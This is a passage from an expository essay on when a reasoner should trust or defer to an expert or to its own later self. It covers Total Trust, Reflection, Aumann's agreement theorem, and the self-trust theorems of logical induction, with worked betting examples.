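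Dorst and colleagues suggest thinking of the informed version as a person's hunch, the opinion she holds before she allows for the possibility that someone else has reasoned better. Her final opinion must lie between her hunch and the considered opinions of the people who might be right instead. The theorem doesn't determine how far she should move, so she can stick to her hunch or give the others a lot of weight.

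### Experts who share a starting point

The theorem implies that a trusted expert never rules out the actual world. It also implies that if she is certain of something, she is certain that the expert is certain of it. An economist had already studied both conditions in a more restricted setting. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, a paper that dates from 1989, considers an agent with one set of starting probabilities. In each world the agent rules out some possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Geanakoplos asks when the agent can expect this information to help, or at least not to hurt, whatever its starting probabilities and whatever the decision. The answer is that it must satisfy three conditions:

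- **Nondelusion:** the agent never rules out the actual world.
- **Knowing that you know:** if the agent leaves a world open, then in that world it would still rule out everything it rules out now.
- **Nesting:** any two sets of possibilities that the agent might be left with either don't overlap, or one contains the other.

If any of these fails, then for some starting probabilities and some decision, the agent would expect to do better without the information. Here, the learner is the agent with the starting probabilities, and the expert is the same agent with the information.

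Geanakoplos wanted to allow for ordinary failures of reasoning, and one of his examples is mathematical proof. Someone who finds a proof knows that the claim is true, but someone who doesn't find one may conclude nothing. He reports the economist Hyun Song Shin's suggestion that an agent that deduces its knowledge from axioms need only satisfy two conditions, nondelusion and knowing that you know. Such an agent might therefore fail to satisfy nesting.

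One of Geanakoplos's betting examples shows the damage this can do. Suppose the learner knows that at least one of two conjectures is provable. It assigns probability 2/7 to only the first being provable, 3/7 to both, and 2/7 to only the second. The expert is a program with the same starting probabilities, which proves whatever is provable but draws no conclusion when it fails to find a proof. If only one conjecture is provable, the program proves it but does not rule out the other, so it assigns probability 3/5 to both being provable. If both are provable, it assigns probability 1 to that.

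Someone now offers a bet that pays $1 if both conjectures are provable and loses $1 otherwise. The program accepts in every case. But the learner thinks the chance of winning is 3/7, so it expects to lose about 14 cents by letting the program decide.

By Theorem 4.1, the problem is the relation between the learner's opinion and the program's possible opinions. Each of the program's possible opinions is modestly informed, but they all give "both provable" a probability of at least 3/5, so the learner's opinion, which gives it 3/7, can't be a mixture of them. A learner that started with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 would totally trust the same program, even though it doesn't share the program's starting point.

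Geanakoplos's theorem doesn't cover that learner, or Ana and Bea. Ana and Bea aren't covered because neither woman rules anything out, so if they had started with the same probabilities, they would still agree. Dorst and colleagues' theorem applies to both cases, but it doesn't explain why any particular expert should have opinions that fit the pattern. They leave that question to theories of evidence, chance and rational change of mind.

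### Infinitely many possibilities

With infinitely many worlds, Total Trust and Value no longer imply each other, as Weatherson shows in *Deference and Infinite Frames* (2026).

In one of Weatherson's examples, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n flips, the expert learns only that it takes at least n. The list of options is endless, and option i pays 2^i dollars if the coin needs more than i flips, and nothing otherwise. The learner values each option at $1. The expert, knowing that there are at least n flips, considers option n tied for best, so she may choose it. If she always does, she never wins anything, because the coin lands tails on flip n. Value therefore fails, although Weatherson proves that the learner totally trusts her.

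In another example, the expert learns that the coin takes *at most* n flips to land tails. Value holds for finite lists of options with bounded payoffs, but Total Trust fails. It fails only for a threshold that the expert's estimate reaches if the coin never lands tails, an event that has probability zero.

These examples may not be much of a problem for a bounded learner. The coin example needs infinitely many options with ever larger prizes, and Weatherson accepts that unbounded payoffs make a model less useful. But he doesn't think finite models are automatically better for finite people. All the models assume superhuman computing ability, and it is simpler to model someone as thinking about a circle than about a polygon with a thousand sides.

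Whether the experts' probabilities can take infinitely many values also matters when a learner has two experts. Suppose the learner would adopt either expert's probability exactly if it heard that one alone. The philosopher Snow Zhang has proved that if the probabilities can take only finitely many values, such a learner can't plan to always settle strictly between the experts when they disagree. Weatherson shows that the plan is possible with infinitely many values. In his example, one expert knows more than the other, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner gives more weight to the expert with the more extreme opinion, who is probably better informed.

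### Trusting a forecaster about rain alone

Theorem 4.1 concerns trust on every question. Alice, the rain forecaster from *Local Trust*, shows how much less the learner needs if it only wants help with the weather. The learner's beliefs about her cover six possibilities, with these chances out of 30:

| Alice's probability of rain | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 7 | 3 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 |
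| 0% | 0 | 6 |

The learner initially gives rain 12 chances in 30, or 40%. If it hears that Alice's forecast is exactly 75%, only the second row is left, and its probability of rain rises to 7/10, or 70%. If it hears that her forecast is *at least* 75%, the first two rows are left, and its probability rises to 9/12, or 75%. The 70% violates Reflection, but the 75% meets the requirement of Total Trust. The learner also meets that requirement at the other thresholds. For example, it gives rain 50% on hearing "at least 25%", and about 17% on hearing "at most 25%".

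Alice's perfect record at 100% barely makes up for her overconfidence at 75%. If the learner thought that rain followed her 75% forecasts 69% of the time, its probability of rain on hearing that her forecast was at least 75% would drop below 75%, and it would no longer totally trust her about rain.

All of this holds even if Alice is not modest, meaning she is certain that her opinions are the expert's. Unlike Ana, she would learn nothing from being told that she was the expert. The learner still departs from her forecast of 75% because it has its own view of how reliable that forecast is.

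If Alice is immodest, the learner can't trust her on every question. Value and Reflection are equivalent for immodest experts, and the learner violates Reflection by giving rain a 70% chance when Alice says 75%. The mixture test gives the same result, because any mixture of an immodest Alice's possible opinions must give rain a 75% chance in the cases where she says 75%.

A ticket with a refund clause shows the difference. It costs 72 cents and pays $1 if it rains, but the seller refunds it in full unless Alice's forecast is exactly 75%. At that forecast, Alice buys the ticket and the learner expects to lose 2 cents. Without the clause, she also buys when her forecast is 100%, and the learner expects to gain an average of 3 cents per purchase. Local trust about rain covers the ordinary ticket but not the one with the clause, because the clause makes the payoff depend on Alice's forecast as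 well as the weather.

Dorst and colleagues say it is easy to prove that a learner willing to let an expert make every decision about a question must also totally trust her about that question. They conjecture the reverse but leave the general case open, so their paper has no local version of Theorem 4.1. The reverse does hold for a question with two answers, such as whether it will rain. Any list of options then amounts to choosing how many rain tickets to hold at various prices, and Total Trust guarantees that the learner expects no loss from the expert's choice at any of those prices.

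### A learner that is unsure of its own opinions

All these results treat the learner's own probabilities as fixed and known. Dorst distinguishes two ways a learner can doubt its opinions. It may know its probabilities but doubt that they are the right response to its evidence, or it may not know what its probabilities are.

Doubt about whether the probabilities are right doesn't affect the theorems. If a learner totally trusts an expert, so does every candidate in the matrix. Ana, for example, knows that she is 90% confident of a but isn't sure that she is the better judge. If a ticket that pays $1 for a costs 60 cents, she expects to gain 30 cents by buying it herself. She expects to gain 36 cents by letting the better judge decide, whoever that is, because if b is true, the better judge is Bea, who would refuse the ticket.

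Not knowing the probabilities is a more serious problem, and a realistic one for a bounded learner, which may have to compute its own opinions. Logical inductors, for example, know their own current prices only to limited precision. The theorems still hold for whatever numbers π stands for, but the learner may be unable to tell whether it satisfies them.

The step from Value to delegation also has a gap. Value compares the expert's choice with each option separately. If the learner knows π, this covers deciding alone, because the learner would pick the same option in every world. But if the learner's opinions might differ from world to world, its choice might too. Deciding alone is then like delegating to a second unseen expert, and Value doesn't compare two experts.

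Weatherson has an example of two sources of information that fits this situation if one of them is the learner's own judgement. There are three worlds and a bet that the learner can take or refuse. In each world, the learner and the expert divide their probability equally among the worlds they leave open:

| Actual world | Payoff of the bet | Learner leaves open | Expert leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
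| 1 | $3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | $9 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −$6 | 3 | 3 |

The expert is at least as well informed as the learner in every world, and the learner's opinions satisfy Total Trust whichever row they come from. Suppose world 1 is actual, so the learner gives each world a probability of one-third. If it knew these were its opinions, it would expect $2 from taking the bet and $3 from letting the expert decide, so it would delegate. But if it isn't sure which row its opinions come from, acting on them would mean taking the bet in worlds 1 and 2 and refusing it in world 3, which is worth $4 on average. The expert earns less because she refuses the bet in world 1. The learner therefore expects to do better alone, even though it totally trusts the expert.

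The link between trust and accuracy has the same weakness, because strictly proper scores guarantee nothing about an estimate that the learner can describe only as "my estimate, whatever it is". As Dorst and colleagues acknowledge, the argument against the anti-expert also changes when the learner doesn't know its own probabilities. A learner that knows them can't think it is bound to choose the losing bet, but one that doesn't might suspect that its probabilities, like the anti-expert's, lean away from the truth.

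This matters more the closer the learner is to the limits of trust. Suppose it knows only that its probability for a is between 40% and 60%. It can still safely delegate to Ana or Bea, because in both worlds the expert's probability is closer to the truth than any number in that range. It has no such margin with Alice. If the learner's 70% for rain after a forecast of 75% is accurate only to within a percentage point, it can't tell whether it totally trusts her about rain.

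## Why can an ideal reasoner trust its later self, and when does that cover someone else?

Theorem 4.1 describes the opinions a trustworthy expert could have, but Dorst and colleagues leave open why anyone would have them. For one expert, the learner's own later self, there is a short explanation. If a learner has unlimited computing power and will revise its opinions in the standard way, its present self can trust its later opinions completely. (A bounded learner needs a different argument, because this one assumes that the learner knows every logical truth.)

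The standard way to update on evidence is conditioning. The learner starts with a set of probabilities, called its prior. When it learns that E is true, its new probability for any claim A is the probability it previously gave A assuming E, written π(A | E).

Suppose a learner thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine has a fault. Tomorrow the learner will run a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. Out of 100 machines like this one, 10 would have a fault, and 9 of those would test positive. So would 9 of the 90 sound machines. A positive result should therefore raise the learner's probability of a fault to 9 in 18, or 50%, and a negative result should lower it to 1 in 82, or about 1%.

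### Why the later estimate deserves trust

Only a positive test result would move the learner's estimate to 50%. If it hears today that tomorrow's estimate will be 50%, it can infer that the test will be positive, so it should move to 50% now. Suppose instead that the learner will run the test twice, with independent errors. A positive and a negative result cancel out and leave it at 10%, in either order. If it hears that it will end up at 10%, it can't tell which result will come first, but both orders support 10%, so 10% is the right estimate now.

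The general proof works the same way. Let B₁, B₂ and so on be the things the later self might learn. If it learns B₁, its probability for A will be π(A | B₁), and likewise for the others. Hearing that this probability will be r rules out every piece of evidence that would lead to a different number. The learner's probability for A is then an average of the numbers that the remaining pieces of evidence would lead to. All of those are r, so the average is r:

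π(A | the later probability of A is r) = r.

The same argument applies to estimates of amounts and to the later self's opinions taken together. The learner therefore satisfies Reflection towards its later self. It should be willing to let its later self make any decision that can be delayed without harm.

### What the proof assumes

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives a version of this proof and sets out what it needs:

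- The learner is certain that its later self will condition on what it learns, starting from the learner's present probabilities.
- The learner is certain that whatever its later self learns will be true.
- The learner knows its own present probabilities. Otherwise it couldn't tell which evidence would lead to r.
- The things the later self might learn exclude one another and cover every possibility.

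The last premise fails for the program in Geanakoplos's example, which learned nothing when it failed to find a proof. So the learner expected to do better without the program, even though the two had the same prior.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should satisfy Reflection towards their own later opinions, without these qualifications. Other philosophers soon found exceptions, several of which Briggs collects. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it shouldn't be 99% confident now that she can fly. William Talbott described someone who is eating spaghetti for dinner but will later forget what she had. She will then be only 10% confident that she had spaghetti, because she has it for one dinner in ten, but that gives her no reason to doubt now that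 she is eating it.

A later self can also go wrong without drugs or forgetting. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) describes a traveller without a watch who thinks a train will either arrive in exactly an hour or never come, with a 50% chance of each. After 55 minutes the traveller won't know whether the hour is up, so their confidence that the train will come will have dropped to, say, 40%. They can predict this drop at the start, but the drop isn't evidence about the train.

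Briggs handles imperfect later selves by subtracting the error that the learner expects:

π(A | the later probability of A is r) = r − D.

D is the average amount by which r exceeds the probability that the evidence would support. In an example from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi will tell the learner how a coin landed, and the learner will believe him completely. The learner is now only 90% sure that Persi will know, and thinks he will guess if he doesn't. If the learner hears now that it will become certain of heads, it should raise its probability of heads to 95%, because a guess would still be right half the time. D is therefore 0.05. If a ticket that pays $1 for heads costs 97 cents, the later self will buy it after hearing "heads", and the present self expects to lose 2 cents on that purchase.

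D can also be zero when the later self makes mistakes, as long as the overestimates and underestimates cancel out at each value of r. Briggs calls this something of a lucky coincidence, but it is enough for Reflection to hold.

Reflection can still apply when a reasoner predicts an unwelcome change of mind. A scientist at a small university may know that most scientists like her come, with good reason, to doubt their discoveries within three months. Luc Bovens offered a case of this kind as a counterexample to Reflection. Briggs disagrees, arguing that if the scientist expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading, she should lower her confidence now.

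### Does it matter that the later self is the same person?

Van Fraassen originally argued that a bookmaker could exploit anyone who violated Reflection. Suppose the learner is 50% likely to take LSQ tomorrow and thinks it has a 1% chance of being able to fly. Today the bookmaker pays the learner 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the learner can fly. They agree to cancel the sale if the learner doesn't take the drug. If it does, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for 99 cents, and the learner loses 98 cents. With an even-money side bet, in which the learner wins 49 cents if it takes the drug and loses 49 cents if it doesn't, it loses 49 cents overall in either case.

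Christensen replied that one person's opinions at different times are like the opinions of different people, which nobody expects to be consistent with each other. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because people couldn't plan or draw inferences if their earlier and later opinions were no more consistent than those of strangers. But Briggs agrees that the bets show only that the learner doubts itself, perhaps correctly, and not that it is inconsistent. Van Fraassen (1995) later defended the principle without relying on bookmakers. He compared the main counterexamples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw what the sirens' song would do to his mind and told his crew to tie him to the mast so that his later self couldn't steer the ship.

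The proof never uses the fact that the later self is the same person, so it can also cover someone else. Suppose a colleague has the learner's prior, knows everything the learner knows, and conditions on some further truth. If the other premises hold too, every step of the proof applies to her, so the learner should satisfy Reflection towards her and let her decide without checking her decision. A drugged later self does not meet the premises, even though it is the same person.

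Elga treats weather forecasters and later selves in the same way. He separates deferring to someone's information from deferring to her judgement, which is how she forms opinions from the information she has. Suppose the learner trusts a forecaster's judgement but has been secretly seeding the clouds. She gives rain 5%. The learner should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding:

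π(rain | P = ρ) = ρ(rain | X),

where X is the learner's extra information. This has the same form as New Reflection.

Like New Reflection, Elga's rule only helps a learner that can see the estimate. If the learner were going to let the forecaster decide without seeing her estimate, it would have to tell her about the clouds first. A learner that expects to forget something has the same problem with its later self, and can solve it by leaving a note.

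Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves a result in the other direction. A change from a prior to a set of possible later opinions can be represented as conditioning if and only if the prior and the later opinions satisfy a general form of Reflection. So if the learner satisfies this principle towards an expert, it can treat her as someone who started from the learner's own prior and then learned something, even if she formed her opinions in a quite different way.

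### An expert with a different prior

Suppose an expert runs the test on the machine. She agrees with the learner that the test is right 90% of the time, but her prior probability of a fault was 50%. A positive result raises her probability of a fault to 90%, and a negative one lowers it to 10%. Someone offers a ticket that costs 70 cents and pays $1 if there is a fault.

The expert will buy the ticket if the test is positive. The learner thinks a positive test is 18% likely, and that a fault would then be only 50% likely. It expects to lose 20 cents if she buys, so letting her decide loses it 3.6 cents on average. If it decided alone, it would refuse the ticket and lose nothing.

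If it could see her estimate, it could do better than simply accept or reject it. An estimate of 90% reveals that the test was positive, so the learner would move to 50% and refuse. Here are its expected gains at several prices:

| Price of ticket | Deciding alone | Delegating unseen | Seeing the estimate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.081 |
| $0.30 | $0 | $0.036 | $0.036 |
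| $0.70 | $0 | −$0.036 | $0 |

The expert is still useful at 30 cents, because she and the learner would both buy after a positive result and refuse after a negative one. At prices between 50 and 90 cents, she does harm by buying a ticket that the learner would refuse if it knew the result. Just under 90 cents, the average loss is about 7 cents.

If the expert had the learner's prior, the learner would never overrule her, so seeing her estimate would add nothing. Hidden estimates therefore matter most when priors differ. Unlike in the case of Ana and Bea, delegating here can be worse than deciding alone, even though the expert is well informed, honest and perfectly logical.

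To the learner, the expert is just like a later self that will overreact to the test. In Briggs's formula, D is 0.4 when her estimate is 90%. Only a learner with a prior of exactly 50% would totally trust her, even about the fault alone. Learners with a wider range of priors would totally trust an expert who reacted less strongly. If the same test took her only to 80% or 20%, any learner with a prior between about 31% and 69% would totally trust her about the fault.

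Seeing the estimate helps only if the learner knows how to interpret it. An expert with a prior of almost 99% would also be at 90% after a *negative* result. A learner that didn't know her prior couldn't tell whether her estimate was evidence for or against a fault.

The learner may also doubt that the estimate came from a proper test. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show how such a learner can still condition on the report. It averages the report's probability if the test was as described and its probability if not, weighted by its trust in the description. Suppose the learner is 80% sure that the expert ran the test, and thinks that otherwise she would report 90% half the time regardless of the fault. Her report of 90% should then bring its probability of a fault to about 34%, rather than the 50% it would reach with full trust. Noor and Yang point out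 that such doubts matter more when the report is rare. For example, someone who gets an email from a work acquaintance asking for money may suspect a scam because the request is so unusual.

### When people know each other's estimates

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

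The proof uses the same averaging as before. Suppose it is common knowledge that the learner's probability for a fault is r and the expert's is s. Let C be everything that is common knowledge between them. Given C, the learner might have seen any of several things, but its probability for a fault would be r in every case. The average over these cases is the probability of a fault given C, so that probability is also r. The same reasoning about the expert shows that it is s. Both calculations use the same prior, so r and s are equal.

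The shared prior is essential. In the example with different priors, the learner can assign a probability of 50% and the expert 90%, and each can know the other's probability and exactly why they differ. Neither has a reason to change their estimate, because they already agree on the test result.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a paper quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", but a summary can leave out what matters. Suppose two people each toss a coin, see only their own, and want to know whether the coins match. Whatever their own coin shows, each puts the chance of a match at 50%, and both know this. They agree, even though they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw.

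A learner can't use the theorem to decide when to delegate to an expert whose estimate it can't see, because a hidden estimate isn't common knowledge. The derivation of self-trust is more useful for this decision. It doesn't require the learner and the expert to exchange opinions, but the learner must be sure that the expert knows at least as much as it does.

### Must rational people share a prior?

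Aumann later argued that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". If he is right, rational people with the same information would assign the same probabilities. Subjectivists about probability, including de Finetti and Savage, deny this. They hold that a person's probabilities must be consistent with each other, but that two consistent people can start from different ones. On that view, neither the 10% nor the 50% has to be a mistake.

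Even if rationality requires a common prior, the learner may not know that it shares one with the expert. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that the usual motivation for common priors supports only the claim that rational people share a prior, not that they know what it is. Without that knowledge, the learner can have good reason to refuse harmless delegation. Suppose the expert's prior is 10%, like the learner's, but the learner thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert's prior is 50%. Letting her decide whether to buy the 70-cent ticket would be harmless, because she would never buy it. But the learner expects to lose 1.8 cents by letting her decide, so it would refuse.

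Elga's paper also bears on whether the learner should keep its own prior after finding out hers. Suppose both priors are judgements about the same background evidence, such as the machine's service history. Elga argues that if the learner considers her as good a judge as itself, it should give her conclusion the same weight as its own. Otherwise it could look back over a series of disagreements, assume that she had made most of the mistakes, and conclude that it was the better judge. He admits that his view seems to require people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question, but he denies that it does.

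If Elga is right, a learner that respects the expert's judgement shouldn't stay at 10% once it knows that she started at 50%. The 3.6-cent loss calculation assumes that the learner has already taken her starting opinion into account, or sees no reason to. Agreeing on a prior would make trust easier to justify, but complete deference would still be rare. As Elga points out, if a learner found out that its forecaster was confident it would rain eggplants, it would conclude that she was crazy rather than defer to her.

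### Different priors and shared evidence

Subjectivists can reply that starting points matter less as evidence accumulates. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this, known as merging of opinions. If two people condition on the same endless stream of evidence, and their priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, then each can be certain that their two sets of probabilities for everything still to come will get arbitrarily close.

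The fault example shows how this happens. Suppose the learner and the expert both see the results of repeated tests with independent errors. Positive and negative results cancel, so only the difference between their numbers matters:

| Positive results minus negative results | Learner's probability of a fault | Expert's probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 98.8% |
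| 3 | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The learner is always one positive result behind the expert. When the difference reaches three, their estimates are about one percentage point apart, so the learner expects to lose at most about a cent by letting the expert decide about a ticket that pays $1.

The theorem doesn't say how long merging will take, and compatibility requires more than agreeing on which finite series of results are possible. Suppose the learner is certain that the test is right 90% of the time, and the expert is certain that the figure is 80%. Neither rules out any finite series of results. But over an endless series, each gives probability zero to the long-run rate the other is certain of. Even when both are almost certain of the fault, the learner will still put the chance that the next test is positive at about 90%, and the expert will put it at about 80%.

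Merging also requires both people to see all the evidence. An unbounded learner that saw it all could work out its own estimate and wouldn't need the expert's.

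## How does a bounded learner come to trust its own later predictions?

An ideal reasoner can trust its later self because it can list everything the later self might learn and work out what each piece of evidence supports. A bounded learner can't do this, because its later self may simply have finished a longer calculation whose result the learner doesn't yet know.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that results from the 1930s by Gödel and others showed that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for a system that deals only in formal proofs. Yet human mathematicians trust their own future reasoning fairly well. Logical induction uses probabilities to give a bounded learner a similar kind of trust, which it derives from a condition about money.

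### A market in sentences

Suppose the learner posts a price every day for each sentence in some mathematical language. As with rain, the price is the learner's probability that the sentence is true, and the learner must buy or sell $1 tickets at that price.

The learner gets its information from a slow theorem prover, which publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The learner tries to assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before they appear on the list.

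A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day based on all the prices so far, including that day's. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, so it could use n² steps but not 2^n.

Many sentences will never be proved or refuted, so it isn't obvious what a trader's tickets are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the list so far. The trader exploits the learner if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit as the days pass.

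Suppose the learner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day.

A trader can also profit from sentences that no one will ever settle. Suppose the prover will show that at least one of two sentences is true but can never show which. A trader buys ten tickets on the first at 20 cents each and ten on the second at 30 cents each, spending $5. Once the prover shows that at least one sentence is true, the tickets are together worth at least $10.

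A learner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader can exploit it by making profits that grow without limit while the trader's risk stays bounded. The older requirement, that no bookmaker can ever guarantee a profit, is too strict for a bounded learner, because a bookmaker only has to know one theorem that the learner doesn't. A logical inductor can still lose some money to a well-informed trader.

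### How the algorithm finds its prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the learner can't check its prices against them one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm combines them into a single large trader, and each day it adds the next one from a list of all efficient traders. It also gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could make the trader lose more than that.

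No one knows in advance how much a successful trader will need to risk, so the algorithm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any one trader could exploit the learner, the combined trader could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's gains and lose at most $2 on the rest.

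The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Suppose it consists of two traders that trade tickets on a single sentence. When the price is x dollars, the first orders 0.8 − x tickets, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. The second orders 0.2 − x tickets, but its orders count half as much. At 60 cents the first buys 0.2 of a ticket and the second, after weighting, sells 0.2. The orders cancel, so the combined trader can't gain that day, whether the sentence is true or false.

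With many sentences, the algorithm has to find all the prices at once. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist if the orders change continuously as the prices change. At those prices, the combined trader buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches for a close approximation that lets the trader gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. Its total gains then stay below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the learner.

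The argument requires each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in the language of arithmetic. A trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, so it would trade at every price. A trader whose orders shift continuously from buying to selling must do nothing at some price in between. Requiring continuity in effect limits how precisely traders can respond to prices.

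### Selling back to the learner

One consequence of the criterion is that the price of every sentence eventually settles down. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40, wait, sell at 60, and make 20 cents each time. It wouldn't need to predict the swings or know whether the sentence was true. It would only have to keep its stakes limited, for example by never holding more than one ticket. (A trader that bought 10 tickets, then 100, then 1,000 could make a profit on every round and still face unlimited possible losses along the way.)

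A similar trade works across different sentences. Suppose an efficient program writes out a new sentence each day, and the learner always later raises that sentence's price to 70 cents. If the learner kept pricing new sentences at 60 cents, a trader could buy one, sell it after the increase, and then repeat the trade with another. So the learner must eventually start pricing each new sentence at close to 70 cents or more as soon as it appears.

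Garrabrant and colleagues call this Preemptive Learning. Its precise form compares each sentence's price on its starting day with the highest price the sentence reaches from that day onwards. In the long run, the lowest level to which the starting prices keep returning equals the lowest level to which the highest prices keep returning. The same holds with high and low reversed. If the learner's changes of mind follow a pattern like this, it learns to make them in advance.

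### What the learner expects to think later

The theorems about future beliefs relate a learner's beliefs on day n ("now") to its beliefs on day f(n) ("later"). The function f, called a deferral function, must always give a day after n, and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself. The second condition ensures that when the later day arrives, an efficient trader has had time to work out which earlier day goes with it. The functions n + 1, 2n and 2^n all qualify. Under 2^n, the later day for day 30 is more than a billion days away.

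Each theorem is about an infinite list of sentences or quantities, one for each day n, that an efficient program can write out. The sign ≈ means the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows.

The quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the learner estimates them from its prices. On day 4, for example, its estimate of X is the average price of the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4". If X is 0.6 and the learner knows this, the average is 0.75. When the learner knows the value, the error on day n is at most 1/n.

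As before, π stands for the learner's own probabilities and P for the expert's, but here the expert is the learner's later self. The learner can form sentences about P because P is the output of a program that it can describe now, even though it can't yet run the program that far.

The first theorem, Expected Future Expectations, is about estimates:

E_now(X) ≈ E_now(E_later(X)).

The learner's present estimate of a quantity is close to what it now expects its later estimate to be, so it won't keep giving low estimates that it expects to raise later.

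No Expected Net Update applies the same idea to probabilities:

π_now(A) ≈ E_now(P_later(A)).

Suppose the learner gives A a probability of 55% and is sure that it will later give A either 90% or 20%. It must then consider those two later predictions about equally likely, since their average is 55%.

These two theorems are not enough for trust, because they only concern averages. The anti-expert, who always leans away from the truth, also had probabilities that averaged out to the learner's own. The next theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, rules out that kind of later self:

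E_now(X × w) ≈ E_now(E_later(X) × w).

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the prices up to the later day. It lets the learner pick out some of the cases its later self might be in. In the example, let X be 1 if A is true and 0 if not, and let w be 1 if the later price is 90 cents and 0 if it is 20 cents. The left-hand side is then the probability the learner gives to A being true *and* the later price being 90 cents. The right-hand side is half of 90%, or 45%, so the learner must give this combination about 45%. Given a later price of 90 cents, it therefore gives A about 90%. If the later self were an anti-expert that gave A 90% only when A was false, the left-hand side would be zero instead of about 45%.

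Self-Trust, which is Theorem 4.12.4 of *Logical Induction*, uses a weight that measures how clearly the later price of A exceeds some probability p:

E_now(A × w) ≳ p × E_now(w).

The A on the left is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it isn't. The sign ≳ means "at least", apart from an error that shrinks to zero. If we divide by E_now(w), the theorem means roughly that the learner's probability for A, given that its later probability will be above p, is at least p. For example, the learner might give A only 30% today and still give it at least 95% on the assumption that it will later be more than 95% sure of A.

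The division is safe only if E_now(w) is not too small. If the learner thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the later price will exceed p, and the theorem's error is still one percentage point, then the theorem gives no useful bound on what the learner thinks in that rare case.

Self-Trust is a bounded version of Simple Trust, the condition that covers only claims and is weaker than Total Trust. But the conditional theorem also gives an approximate version of Total Trust for bounded quantities. If w is zero unless the later estimate of X exceeds a threshold t, then E_later(X) × w is always at least t × w, so

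E_now(X × w) ≳ t × E_now(w).

This is enough to let the learner delegate a simple choice to its later self. Suppose the learner can pay t dollars for a share that pays X, or let its later self decide. The later self will buy more of the share the more clearly its estimate exceeds t, up to one whole share. By the conditional theorem, the learner expects the later self's purchases to at least break even. It also expects to miss almost no gain from the purchases the later self declines, because the later self declines only when its estimate is below t or barely above it. So the learner expects waiting to do at least about as well as buying or refusing now.

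The theorem also gives a bounded learner reason to expect its later self to be more accurate. If w is the later price, the theorem implies that the learner expects its later squared error to be no higher than its present one, apart from the vanishing error. In the example, the learner expects a squared error of 0.2475 at 55%. It expects 0.09 if it moves to 90% and 0.16 if it moves to 20%, for an average of 0.125.

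### A sentence about its own later price

Self-Trust is complicated because a simpler requirement fails for some sentences. Under the simpler requirement, the learner's probability for A, given that A's later price is at least 50 cents, must be at least 50%. A good reasoner should violate that requirement for those sentences.

Let A be the sentence "On the later day, the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents." A is false if its later price is 50 cents or more, so conditional on such a price, the learner should give A a probability of zero.

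The price of such a sentence ends up extremely close to 50 cents on the later day. Traders would buy the sentence if its price were clearly lower, because it would then be true, and sell it if its price were clearly higher, because it would then be false. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price gets so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 50 cents it will land on. For a similar sentence about 80 cents, the price looks about 80% likely to land below 80 cents.

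So the learner now gives about a 50% chance that the later price of the 50-cent sentence will be 50 cents or more. If Self-Trust used a sharp threshold, its left-hand side would be zero, because A is never true when the later price is that high. The right-hand side would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

The theorem avoids this by using a continuous threshold. The weight is zero when the later price is at or below p, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 when the price is p + δ. Here δ is a small positive number, which may get smaller from day to day. With p at 50 cents and δ at 1 cent, the two kinds of threshold compare as follows:

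| Later price | Sharp threshold (at least 50 cents) | Continuous threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9 cents | 0 | 0 |
| 50.01 cents | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50.5 cents | 1 | 0.5 |
| 52 cents | 1 | 1 |

A price barely above 50 cents now gets a weight near zero. The learner expects the later price to be that close to 50 cents, so it expects the weight to be near zero, and both sides of the inequality are near zero too. If p is 48 cents instead, the learner expects the weight to be about 1 and gives A a probability of about 50%, again as the theorem requires.

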